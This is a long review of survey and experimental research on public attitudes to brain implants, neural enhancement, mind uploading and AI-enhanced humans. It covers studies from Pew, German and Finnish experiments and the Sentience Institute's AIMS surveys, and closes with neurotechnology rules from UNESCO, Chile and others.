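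In the 2016 survey, 69% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about brain chips for healthy people and 34% were very or somewhat enthusiastic, so a few people must have been both. In the 2021 survey, only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad and 31% were unsure. More people wanted a chip for themselves than thought chips would be good for society. This would make sense if they expected a chip to give them an advantage that would disappear, or turn into an obligation, once everyone had one.

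Pew also asked whether the idea meddled with nature and crossed a line, or was no different from other ways humans have tried to better themselves. Americans were about evenly divided in 2016, while in 2021 about six in ten said it crossed a line. But in the same 2021 survey, 77% favoured using brain chips to help paralysed people move and 64% favoured using them to treat age-related mental decline. Many people must therefore have objected to the chip as unnatural only when its purpose was enhancement.

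In 2021, 59% said they would find the chip more acceptable if people could turn its effects on and off, and 53% if it did not require surgery. Someone who opposed the chip regardless of its consequences should not care about either change. However, people who would find the chip more acceptable might still find it unacceptable. Scott and colleagues asked whether respondents would prohibit GM food whatever its benefits, but Pew did not ask this about the chips, so there is no comparable estimate of absolutist opposition to brain implants.

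### How much the purpose matters

Polls usually change several features of a device at once, but Sattler and Pietralla (2022), in *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, varied purpose and invasiveness separately. Their participants came from a panel of German adults recruited at random by telephone by a polling firm, which is better than relying on volunteers. In one experiment, 1,090 people each read a description of a device that stimulates the brain, and in the other, 1,089 each read a description of a BCI. The device was either worn or implanted, and its purpose was either to treat illness or to improve a healthy person's performance. Participants then rated from 0 to 4 how morally acceptable the device was and how willing they would be to use it.

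| Effect on the 0–4 rating | Stimulator: acceptability | Stimulator: willingness | BCI: acceptability | BCI: willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement instead of treatment | −2.15 | −2.22 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
| Implanted instead of worn | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The purpose of a device, treatment or enhancement, mattered five to ten times as much as its invasiveness. If the groups were about equal in size, stimulators had an average acceptability of roughly 3.1 for treatment and 0.9 for enhancement, and the figures for BCIs were similar. So fear of surgery cannot be the main reason Germans accept these devices for patients and reject them for healthy people. For BCIs, the drop in acceptability from treatment to enhancement did not reliably depend on whether the device was an implant or something the user could take off.

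The result for stimulators was slightly different, in that implanting the device made enhancement less acceptable but hardly affected the acceptability of treatment. We would expect this if people were weighing risks against benefits. If wires in the brain simply repelled them, implantation would probably have made treatment less acceptable too.

The German gap between treatment and enhancement is surprisingly large compared with the gap in the American study by Medaglia and colleagues, which was only about 0.4 points, also on a five-point scale. Their imaginary stimulator had no side effects, so some of the difference may reflect the risks that Germans expected from real devices. But the studies also differed in country, sampling and how they described enhancement. Sattler and Pietralla also found a large gap even for worn devices, which most people would consider fairly safe. The Germans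 may also have seen no need for a device that only improved performance at work or in their spare time.

Moral acceptability and willingness to use were strongly correlated in Germany (0.81 and 0.83), whereas Medaglia and colleagues found only a weak relationship. The German correlation is partly due to the study's design. Describing a device as a treatment raised both ratings, which would produce a strong correlation even if the two judgements were only weakly related within each group.

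### The limit at superhuman ability

People object to some levels of enhancement more than others. In *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022) ran six experiments in which people read short stories about someone with a brain implant. Most stories concerned memory, and others concerned general intelligence or emotional stability. In the treatment version, the implant relieved an ailment. In the enhancement versions, it raised the person either to the best human level or to a level no human has reached. Participants said how much they approved of the implant and how fair they thought it was, and answered questions measuring how much they dehumanized the person who had it.

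Participants generally approved of relieving ailments and of reaching the human optimum, but were more opposed to superhuman abilities. Their approval of reaching the optimum contrasts with the low German ratings for enhancement, perhaps because Sattler and Pietralla asked about improving performance without saying by how much.

Several things could explain a limit at the superhuman level. Superhuman memory might seem unnatural in a way that an excellent human memory does not. It might also seem more unfair, because nobody without an implant could match it, whereas a person with the best human memory still competes with other gifted people. People might also have expected a more powerful device to be more dangerous. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary safety and access as well as the level of ability.

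The most recent experiments found a smaller effect of purpose. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, November 2026) reports two German studies of hypothetical wearable BCIs by researchers at Volkswagen and Chemnitz University of Technology. In one, 1,142 people each read about a BCI for concentration, sight or hand control. The BCI restored a lost ability, maintained an average one, improved it or extended it beyond the normal range. People judged restoration more favourably than the other purposes, but this difference accounts for only about 3% of the variation in moral judgements (standardised coefficient 0.17). In Sattler and Pietralla's experiments, purpose accounted for most of the 43% to 54% of variation that their models explained.

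The reason the two German results differ so much is unclear. Wehrle's group asked whether each device was fair, just, morally right, ethical and acceptable to society, and participants may not have seen a device that only maintains an average ability as enhancement. These participants also came from a commercial online panel. The direction of the result is well supported, but the size of the gap between treatment and enhancement is hard to generalize from one study to another.

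In the same experiment, people judged BCIs for concentration less favourably than those for sight or hand control. Furrer and colleagues found a related pattern in a 2025 survey of Americans, which compared deep brain stimulation with focused ultrasound, magnetic stimulation and pills as treatments for severe problems of mood, memory or movement. People considered the implant the most invasive option, and they expected treatments for mood or memory to change the patient more than treatments for movement. The survey covered only treatment, so people evidently worry about changes to the self even when no enhancement is involved. This finding fits the reluctance to alter fundamental traits that Riis and colleagues found with drugs.

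### Whether enhanced people seem less human

To dehumanize someone is to see them as less than fully human, for instance as cold or machine-like. Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) tested whether people dehumanize users of products that greatly improve thinking. They measured whether people denied that these users had emotional ability and likened them to robots. People dehumanized users who raised their abilities above the normal level, but not those who used the same products to restore lost abilities. Castelo and colleagues concluded that dehumanization is one reason consumers are reluctant to use enhancement products.

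Since the product was the same in both cases, technology in the head is not enough to make someone seem like a machine. But the person regaining a lost ability had also suffered, and readers may have attributed more emotional depth to that person out of sympathy. It is also uncertain whether dehumanization causes disapproval, since a reader who already thought enhancement was cheating might describe the user as cold to express disapproval.

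Wehrle and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study by Villa and colleagues in which people saw disabled users of augmentation as less dangerous, more sociable in their motives and easier to relate to than able-bodied users. They rated users of cognitive augmentation lower for authenticity and achievement than users of devices for movement or the senses. Wehrle and colleagues suggest that the favourable view of disabled users may reflect a stereotype of disabled people as warm but not very competent. If so, the favourable view of implanted patients depends partly on condescension, and people might view a disabled person less favourably if that person used a device to outperform colleagues.

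In their second study, Wehrle and colleagues asked 1,201 Germans to imagine driving with a wearable BCI that responded to their mental workload. Some imagined being physically and mentally fit, and others imagined having a physical or intellectual disability. Moral approval was slightly higher in the disability version (standardised coefficient 0.09). This is a weak test of how people see others, because participants were imagining themselves, and an unspecified intellectual disability may have raised doubts about whether the driver should be on the road.

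### Disgust, unnaturalness and other worries

When researchers ask people about specific risks, concerns about the user's identity and about practical consequences come up more than disgust. Sample, Sattler and colleagues (2019), in *Do publics share experts' worries about brain-computer interfaces?*, surveyed 1,403 people in Germany, Canada and Spain. The answers fell into two groups, worries about the user, such as changes to the self, and worries about consequences, such as new forms of hacking. Women and religious people were more concerned about both. In a later paper, the same researchers reported that the seriousness of a device failure had been respondents' second greatest concern.

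The survey took its list of concerns from academic ethics, where disgust seldom appears as a risk for people to rate, so its results show that ordinary people share many of the experts' worries but can't show that disgust is unimportant. Open questions are more useful for finding out whether disgust matters. When Wehrle and colleagues asked people to explain their moral judgements of the BCIs in their own words, participants mentioned manipulation, risk, autonomy, fairness and unnaturalness. Some people therefore raise unnaturalness unprompted, although the study did not measure how much it affected their judgements. Wehrle and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which perceived naturalness statistically accounted for part of the link between type of augmentation and moral judgement. This is some of the most direct evidence that unnaturalness matters for these devices,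 but like any analysis of this kind, it assumes that the judgement about naturalness comes before the moral one.

Posts on social media are less informative. In 2025, Almanna and colleagues analysed about ten years of X posts about BCIs and found more positive posts than negative ones. But people who choose to post about BCIs are unusually interested in them, and a program that labels posts as positive or negative does not distinguish revulsion from fear of hackers.

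Doctors and engineers who work with brain implants also have reservations about enhancement. *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* (Kostick-Quenet, Kalwani and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 23 American researchers about stimulators that adjust themselves to the patient's brain activity. Most (70%) thought such devices could be used for enhancement, but all of them thought nobody should consider it until scientists better understood which parts of the brain to target. Their most common worry was safety (61%). One said surgery could "wreck" or kill someone who was essentially normal. Some (35%) raised fairness, including the possibility that students would need a stimulator to succeed at college.

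In the same interviews, 43% of the 23 researchers called enhancement unnecessary, unnatural or aberrant. One researcher found it "a little bit scary" to ask when people would become augmented humans. All 23 worked on trials that involved brain surgery, and five were neurosurgeons, so squeamishness about operations probably doesn't explain their unease. However, the category combines the view that enhancement is unnatural with the much milder view that healthy people don't need it, so it is unclear how many held each view.

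The review *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* describes people who find devices inside the body repulsive because they regard the body as sacred, but adds that this disgust generally does not extend to medical implants such as pacemakers. A pacemaker involves surgery, wires and a foreign object next to the heart. If people accept this calmly, either familiarity has reduced their disgust or the medical purpose prevents it, and both are possible for brain implants.

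Of the experiments on brain devices, only the one by Koverola and colleagues measured disgust sensitivity; those by Sattler and Pietralla, Wehrle and colleagues, and Pew did not. Koverola's group found that people were more inclined to condemn technologies such as brain implants if they were more sensitive to sexual disgust or cared more about the binding moral foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). People who knew more science fiction were more approving, though they may already have liked technology.

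The link with sexual disgust is odd if people object to the operation itself. Someone repelled by an opened skull should be easier to identify from their pathogen disgust than from a question about overhearing strangers have sex, which has nothing to do with blood or infection. Koverola and colleagues treat sexual disgust and the binding foundations as typical of a conservative outlook, so disgust sensitivity may only indicate who holds traditional views about sex, the body and human nature. Purity may matter in its own right, but we can't tell from a score that combines it with loyalty and authority.

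Sattler and Pietralla's results also allow a rough estimate of how much bodily disgust could matter. Implanted devices were rated at most 0.35 points lower than worn ones on a scale from 0 to 4. That difference includes any disgust at cutting into the head, as well as fear of infection, pain and permanent damage, so disgust can account for only part of it, unless worn devices caused nearly as much disgust. The true effect may be larger because written descriptions are less vivid than a real operation, but disgust would have to be far stronger in real life to affect ratings as much as the device's purpose did.

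Perceived unnaturalness could have a larger role, because it may be one reason why purpose matters so much. Unfairness and the lack of any medical need may be others. Religious people in Sattler and Pietralla's study found the devices somewhat less acceptable, which fits the idea that beliefs about a natural or God-given order matter. But the most religious people scored only about 0.2 points lower than the least religious, and religiosity had no reliable effect on willingness to use the devices. On present evidence, an implant's purpose and expected effects explain far more of public opinion than bodily disgust does, and nobody has measured how much of the remaining opposition comes from perceived unnaturalness.

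### Blame for refusing a device

Some people may face pressure to accept a BCI. *Brain-computer interfaces, disability, and the stigma of refusal* (Sample, Sattler and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments on this with about 1,460 Americans. Participants read about Steven, a cashier who uses a wheelchair and has weak arms. He can scan groceries but struggles to reach the touch screen on his till, so he often asks colleagues for help. His physiotherapist suggests a BCI, paid for by his insurance, that would let him control the screen by thought and serve customers as fast as the average person. Steven either accepts or refuses. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they blamed him for his decision, how angry they would feel and whether he should have to use the device against his will.

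In the first experiment, refusing the device raised blame by 2.1 points and anger by 1.4. It did not increase support for forcing Steven to use the device, although some participants supported this whatever he decided. The second experiment varied how well the BCI worked. Refusing again raised blame and anger, and the effect was about the same whether the device would leave him slower than average, as fast as average or much faster.

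Participants did blame Steven somewhat more when the device promised above-average speed. Sample and colleagues mention fear of cyborgs as a possible reason, but participants did not limit the extra blame to cases where he accepted the device, and someone afraid of cyborgs should have been glad if he refused. The finding is also uncertain because the paper reports the same confidence interval for it as for the effect on anger in the first experiment, which is probably an error.

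Reliability made a clearer difference to how people assigned blame. In the third experiment, refusing a device that seldom malfunctioned raised blame by 1.6 points, and refusing one with a moderate risk of malfunction raised it by 1.0. When the risk was high, refusing did not raise blame, and participants leaned towards blaming Steven more for accepting. The same people read about a disabled taxi driver whose slow driving had delayed a passenger's arrival at hospital. They blamed him more for refusing a BCI only if the device was reliable.

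Average blame and anger were mostly below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was not hostile to a disabled person who refused. The participants were paid online workers, mostly men, and do not represent the American public. A more important limitation is that Steven's BCI was a set of sensors worn like a baseball cap. People would probably be more forgiving of someone who refused brain surgery, since the reason for refusing is obvious. But the results on reliability suggest that this sympathy could shrink if implants became safe and routine. When Pew asked in 2021 about brain chips for healthy people, about six in ten Americans expected that people would feel pressure to get one if the chips became widespread.

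Disabled people may have reasons for refusing that the story about Steven leaves out. *Qualitative assessment of patients’ attitudes and expectations toward BCIs* (2015) reports interviews with ten patients, of whom six were very positive about BCIs, two were very sceptical and two were ambivalent. Patients who were less satisfied with the help they got from other people had higher hopes for the technology. Some patients, who were satisfied with how they managed their work and private lives, objected that doctors and the public define disabled people by what they cannot do. Someone in Steven's position might refuse the device because he gets on well with the colleagues who help him, or because he thinks the shop should move the screen.

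## Mind uploading, human-machine hybrids and AI itself

An implant adds something to a living brain, whereas mind uploading would replace the brain with a software copy of the person's mind. Nobody can do this to a human being, and philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Attitudes to uploading can still help separate disgust from perceived unnaturalness, because an upload has no wound that could become infected but is less natural than any implant.

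### A scientist who wakes up inside a computer

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story, based on an idea of the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a scientist injects himself with microscopic machines. The machines travel to his brain and replace his nerve cells one at a time, copying each cell's function to a computer. After the last cell, the machines shut down and his body drops limp to the floor. He then wakes up inside the computer.

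Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed with statements about the scientist, for example that he had acted irresponsibly or that his action should be illegal. They also filled in questionnaires about their morals and personality. The table shows how much condemnation rose or fell, in each study's final analysis, with each extra point on three of these questionnaires, which were also scored from 1 to 7.

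| Study | Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans online | +0.25 | Not reported | −0.10 |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | +0.23 | Not measured | −0.24 |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | +0.27 | +0.20 | −0.29 |
| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students online | +0.14 | +0.17 | −0.21 |

People who cared more about purity condemned the scientist more in all four studies. The effect is moderate. Someone with the highest possible purity score would condemn him roughly 0.8 to 1.6 points more than someone with the lowest. Science fiction fans were more approving, perhaps because the idea was familiar to them or because people who like the idea of machine minds seek out stories about them.

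Fear of infection did not seem to explain the condemnation. Aversion to germs did not predict it in the pilot, nor did pathogen disgust in Study 2. In the last two studies the scientist swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle, and purity still mattered. Asked directly how disgusting or "dirty" his actions were, participants gave average ratings between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7, so most probably felt little disgust.

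Laakasuo and colleagues also varied where the scientist's mind went. Participants judged him about the same whether it ended up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The researchers concluded that people object to the transfer itself, not its destination, which would mean the objection isn't specifically to machines. But only about 40 people read each version, too few to detect a modest difference.

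Religious Americans condemned uploading more than other Americans did. In Finland, religiosity made no difference once the researchers accounted for people's views on purity and authority.

### Why sexual disgust is a puzzle

According to the theory behind the questionnaire, sexual disgust evolved to steer people away from unsuitable partners. Nobody in the story has sex or looks for a partner, and by the end the main character has no body. In *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021), Laakasuo said his team had found the link repeatedly but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

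Some questions about sexual disgust describe being treated as an object, such as learning that someone you dislike has sexual fantasies about you. The 2018 paper speculates that people who are especially bothered by this may also dislike the idea of treating a mind as something to move from one container to another. This is possible, but it would not explain why the same scale includes overhearing two strangers have sex, where nobody is treating the listener as an object.

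A simpler explanation is that both questionnaires partly measure traditional attitudes to sex. The purity questionnaire includes an item on whether chastity is an important virtue, and people who think so may also hold traditional views about the body and human nature. Koverola's group, which shares several members with Laakasuo's, also linked sexual disgust to condemnation of brain implants and treated it as part of a conservative outlook. This explanation could hold even though purity and sexual disgust each predicted condemnation with the other held constant, because two imperfect measures of one trait can each add information about it. The obvious test would have been to control for religiosity or politics, but the reported analyses of sexual disgust did not.

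### Machiavellianism and belief in an afterlife

Laakasuo's group later surveyed 1,007 English speakers online about mind uploading. Dolan reports that approval was higher among people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others and to believe that the end justifies the means. People who would sacrifice one person for the greater good in moral dilemmas also approved more, but Machiavellianism predicted approval even after the researchers accounted for this. Laakasuo worries that a few self-serving people who want to live forever will argue for uploading on the grounds that it benefits everyone. The survey can't show that this will happen, because it measured approval of a fictional scientist rather than desire to be uploaded. We also can't infer much about the typical supporter from the link with Machiavellianism.

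Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, used the same survey to study beliefs about death. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval of mind uploading averaged 4.6 among people who believed that the mind ends with the body, 4.2 among those who were unsure and 3.9 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. Believers in an afterlife may approve less because they don't need a secular substitute for heaven, or because they think that a computer can't hold a soul.

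In Study 2 of the 2018 paper, people who were more anxious about death approved slightly more, as the idea of a substitute would predict. But the link was no longer reliable after the researchers added sexual disgust to the analysis. The findings on the afterlife are exploratory. They also come from the same 1,007 people as the findings on Machiavellianism, so the two papers are not independent studies.

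Even the believers were close to the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was not horrified by uploading. But about two thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, so the sample is a poor guide to American opinion.

### Would Americans ban AI-enhanced humans?

National surveys find more hostility to merging people with machines. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation that studies the moral status of animals and AI, runs a survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, reported the results for 2021, and Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, reported two surveys from 2023. In all three, most respondents agreed with a ban on developing each of the following:

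| Survey | Respondents | AI-enhanced humans | Robot-human hybrids | AI that can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 63% | 65% | 58% |
| April–May 2023 (main) | 1,169 | 66% | 68% | 62% |
| May–July 2023 (supplement) | 1,099 | 71% | 72% | 70% |

These percentages leave out people who had no opinion, and they count "somewhat agree" as support.

The main 2023 survey is a better comparison with 2021 than the supplement, because it repeated the 2021 questions. It shows opposition to AI-enhanced humans and hybrids rising by only two or three points, which is within the margin of error. The eight-point rise for AI-enhanced humans in the table comes from comparing 2021 with the supplement. The supplement was conducted just weeks after the main survey but concentrated on the dangers of AI, including human extinction, which may have made people more cautious about everything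 else. Chance may also explain some of the difference.

A more serious problem is that the survey didn't define "AI-enhanced human" or "robot-human hybrid" for respondents. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, list the terms they defined for the supplement, and these two are not among them. An "AI-enhanced human" might be a person with an AI-powered hearing aid or a half-metal soldier in a film. Most respondents were probably thinking of something closer to the soldier, since most Americans favoured medical brain chips in a 2021 Pew survey.

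People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In the supplement, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation to slow AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it, so some people must have agreed with both. All three ban questions were phrased as statements of support, which probably raised the figures somewhat.

Results also depend on where researchers find their respondents. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,099 Americans from Ipsos and similar panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that many psychologists use to recruit participants. Both samples were meant to be representative, but *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports reliable differences between them on 82% of the questions. In the Ipsos sample 66% would ban AI that can feel, compared with 57% on Prolific. The Ipsos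 sample also scored 4.8 out of 6 on an index of caution about such technologies, compared with 4.5 on Prolific. In the 2023 supplement, this index averaged answers about the three bans in the table.

Prolific users were more liberal, more educated and more used to AI, but the characteristics the researchers measured explained only about 8% of the gap in caution. Reweighting a Prolific sample to match the population would therefore leave most of the gap. Laakasuo's survey of 1,007 people also used Prolific, which is another reason to expect the general public to accept uploading less than his participants did.

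In the 2023 supplement, 59% opposed uploading, which is less than the share who would ban enhanced humans. This is surprising because people can oppose something without wanting to ban it. It is also surprising if people object more to technologies that depart further from ordinary human life, since an upload departs further than an enhanced human does. The wording may explain this. One of the two questions about uploading mentioned living longer without disease as well as no longer being "truly human", while the question about enhanced humans mentioned no benefits.

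People can oppose the creation of uploads and still believe they deserve moral concern. In the main 2023 survey, respondents said they should show more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for any of the ten other kinds of AI listed, including human-like companion robots. The copies' average rating was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### The moralization of AI

Some people may dislike the idea of an AI-enhanced human because they dislike AI. The psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (including Yoel Inbar, who also worked on the GM food studies) examined moral opposition to AI in a working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. Its latest version contains four studies.

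The first study measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces co-author Michael Inzlicht's summary of the results. AI attracted slightly more moral language than GM organisms and vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

Inzlicht, introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), says attitudes to AI have turned from preferences into a matter of good and evil. Headlines are weak evidence for this, because they show how journalists write about AI, not what readers think of it. Even a neutral report that artists have accused a company of theft would contain moral language.

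For the other three studies, the team surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Few participants opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents took this position on AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI, but apparently not on chatbots, the fourth application. Absolutists about AI are thus much rarer than absolutists about GM food, who made up about 45% of Scott and colleagues' respondents.

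The GM research also gives reason to doubt that these people would oppose AI whatever its benefits. Almost no absolutists remained once Royzman's group had clarified the question, and the same check would be worth running on opponents of AI. But some of them may have a good reason for ignoring benefits. An illustrator who believes that a company trained its model on stolen drawings can object to the theft however useful the model is.

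The team also tested whether people object to each use of AI separately or have one general attitude. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for checking whether a few underlying traits could produce a pattern of answers. A model with a single trait fitted the answers best, so people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others. The researchers take this as a sign that people have moral intuitions first and find reasons afterwards. Inzlicht writes that someone who keeps changing their reasons for opposing AI is probably feeling rather than thinking.

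The statistics don't establish that order. Distrust of the companies that make AI, or a belief that AI is generally harmful, would also lower people's opinion of AI art, legal AI and AI companions at the same time. In both cases a single trait would fit the data even though the person had started with a reason. People can also have several reasons for one opinion, so someone who loses an argument about water use and moves on to another reason isn't necessarily making it up.

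The best evidence that the attitude matters comes from behaviour. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, even when using it would have benefited them. The researchers had measured some participants' attitudes up to 573 days before the behaviour, so people probably weren't inventing a principle to justify what they had just done. But those with strong objections may already have been avoiding AI when they first answered, and something else, such as working in a profession that AI threatens, could explain both the attitude and the avoidance.

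In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable but questions whether it actually is, given what is known about AI and how people come to moralize things.

### Whether the attitude would extend to implants

No study seems to have tested whether people who moralize AI also object to implants that contain it. If a single trait leads people to reject AI in art, law and companionship, it probably also leads them to reject AI in the brain, where it would be harder to avoid and closer to their own thoughts.

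Medical implants could still be an exception. In Sattler and Pietralla's German experiments, a device's purpose mattered far more than whether it was implanted. A person who refuses to use a chatbot at work might be glad that a speech implant with a language model lets a paralysed patient talk. The same person might object if a healthy colleague had a language model suggesting sentences during meetings. In the second case, dislike of AI would add to existing objections about fairness and who deserves credit.

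Moral opposition to AI can't explain most of the support for banning AI-enhanced humans. Few Americans oppose AI outright, yet about two thirds of those with an opinion would ban enhanced humans. Many supporters of a ban must therefore be fairly comfortable with AI as a tool but object to something about joining it to a person. They might fear losing control of their own minds, expect enhanced people to dominate everyone else, or think the combination is unnatural. The AIMS questions do not distinguish between these objections.

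A fairly simple experiment could measure how much the mention of AI affects acceptance of an implant. Researchers would describe the same implant to everyone, but tell only half of the participants that its software was AI. They would also vary whether the user was a patient or a healthy person, and measure participants' attitudes to AI some weeks earlier. If people who moralize AI rejected the implant only when the description mentioned AI, their attitude to AI would have carried over to the implant. If they rejected both versions, they would probably have a broader objection to technology in the brain. The experiment would reveal little about merging in the strict sense, because participants would have to imagine an AI whose output felt like their own ideas, and nobody has experienced that.

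### Religious and political opposition to transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Its opponents include churches and politicians, whose statements include reasons that survey answers omit.

The Catholic Church has published several such statements. In January 2025 the Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI. It treats human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, body and soul, and describes AI as a product of that intelligence, not another form of it. It also warns that substituting a human artefact for God would be idolatry. In 2026 the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, addressed transhumanism directly in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*. The commission regards human life as a gift and rejects the hope of escaping the body's limits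 through technology. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

Laakasuo and colleagues note that Leon Kass openly appealed to disgust when he condemned technologies of this kind. The Vatican's argument rests instead on a belief about what a person is, so it would apply equally to a clean, painless and perfectly safe upload. It resembles a concern with purity or naturalness in that evidence about safety would not address it. The argument does not commit Catholics to opposing every implant, since the Church has long accepted medicine that restores what illness or injury has taken. Most people in the surveys draw a similar line between treatment and enhancement, whatever their religion.

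Not all religious believers reject transhumanism. In 2018, Laakasuo and colleagues wrote that the Mormon Transhumanist Association and the Christian Transhumanist Association both claimed growing memberships. The surveys don't show how many ordinary Catholics have heard of the Vatican's reasoning or share it.

In American politics, some of the most explicit opposition comes from the populist right. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. Much of his speech was about ordinary workers and the power of technology companies, concerns that many people on the left share. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, has made the writer Joe Allen the transhumanism editor of his programme *War Room*.

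Bannon also signed a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Other signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not mention merging with AI, and the ban it proposes is conditional, unlike an absolutist answer in a survey.

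## Laws and standards for neurotechnology

Neurotechnology means devices that measure or alter nervous system activity, from headbands to implants. Most Americans who give an opinion in polls would ban AI-enhanced humans, but the rules on neurotechnology largely concern who may collect brain data, who must consent and how safe a device must be. None of the rules in the table imposes a general ban on enhancing consenting adults.

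| Rule | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Enhancement of healthy people | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Data, consent, purpose | Nobody; it advises governments | Asks states to ban some kinds | Adopted November 2025 |
| Chile's constitution | Use on people, brain data | The state, companies and individuals | Leaves the question to ordinary law | In force since 2021; detailed bill pending in April 2026 |
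| US state neural data laws | Data | Businesses under state privacy law | No restriction | Five states by mid-2026 |
| US MIND Act | Federal agencies' use of neurotechnology, after a study | Federal agencies | No ban | In a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| EU device rules | Safety | Manufacturers and sellers | Legal if the device is safe enough | In force; some older products have until 2029 |
| China's ethics guidelines | Purpose, consent, safety, data | Researchers, as guidance | Limited research under strict supervision | Issued in 2024 |
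| US microchip laws | Compulsion | Employers in some states, everyone in others | Voluntary implants generally stay legal | In force in about a dozen states |

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that governments can base their own policies on. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, so the Recommendation will have even less influence there.

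The Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO have published a guide to the Recommendation. Much of it concerns consent and data. Workers should be free to refuse neurotechnology, and employers should not collect brain data outside working hours. Data on eye movements and heart rate should have the same protection as brain data when a company uses them to infer what someone is thinking or feeling.

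On enhancement, the guide says only that national rules should not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, describes stronger provisions in UNESCO's framework. Under these, governments should prohibit any pressure on people to enhance themselves, and any enhancement that undermines dignity, identity or equal opportunity. They should also say which enhancements are acceptable, which are off limits and which need strict oversight.

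Pressure and unequal opportunity are fairly concrete concerns, but dignity and identity are much vaguer. A government that regards any AI in the brain as a threat to human identity could cite the Recommendation to support a ban. Another could accept the same wording and allow nearly everything, arguing that adults express their identity by choosing how to change themselves.

The Recommendation is firmer about children. It says governments should allow medical uses and other well-justified ones, such as helping students with learning difficulties, but nobody should use neurotechnology to improve a healthy child's performance. Smedley (2025), writing for the British commission, summarises this more broadly as advice against non-therapeutic use. This rule comes closer than any other in the table to rejecting a whole category of enhancement. The guide's reasons are that the long-term effects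 on a developing brain are unknown, children have limited capacity to consent, and schools and classmates may pressure them. None of these reasons depends on enhancement being unnatural, and the first would weaken if long-term studies found a device safe for teenagers.

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity (Diario Oficial, 2021). Under the amendment, ordinary law must set the conditions and restrictions for using technology on people, and must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

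According to the legislative record, Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), five Chilean senators proposed the amendment in October 2020, weeks after Neuralink demonstrated its implant in a pig. They cited Elon Musk's aim of raising human intelligence by putting AI in the brain, and asked who would get such an enhancement and what would happen to everyone else.

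The senators' first draft said that nobody could use technology to "increase, decrease or disturb" a person's integrity without consent. This would have allowed enhancement for anyone who agreed to it. The final text drops both the phrase and the explicit requirement of consent, which gives legislators more room to restrict enhancement. Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University who advised the senators, suggested that medical panels should decide who receives cognitive enhancement, as they do with organ transplants. He wanted to ration enhancement rather than forbid it, so that access would not depend on money.

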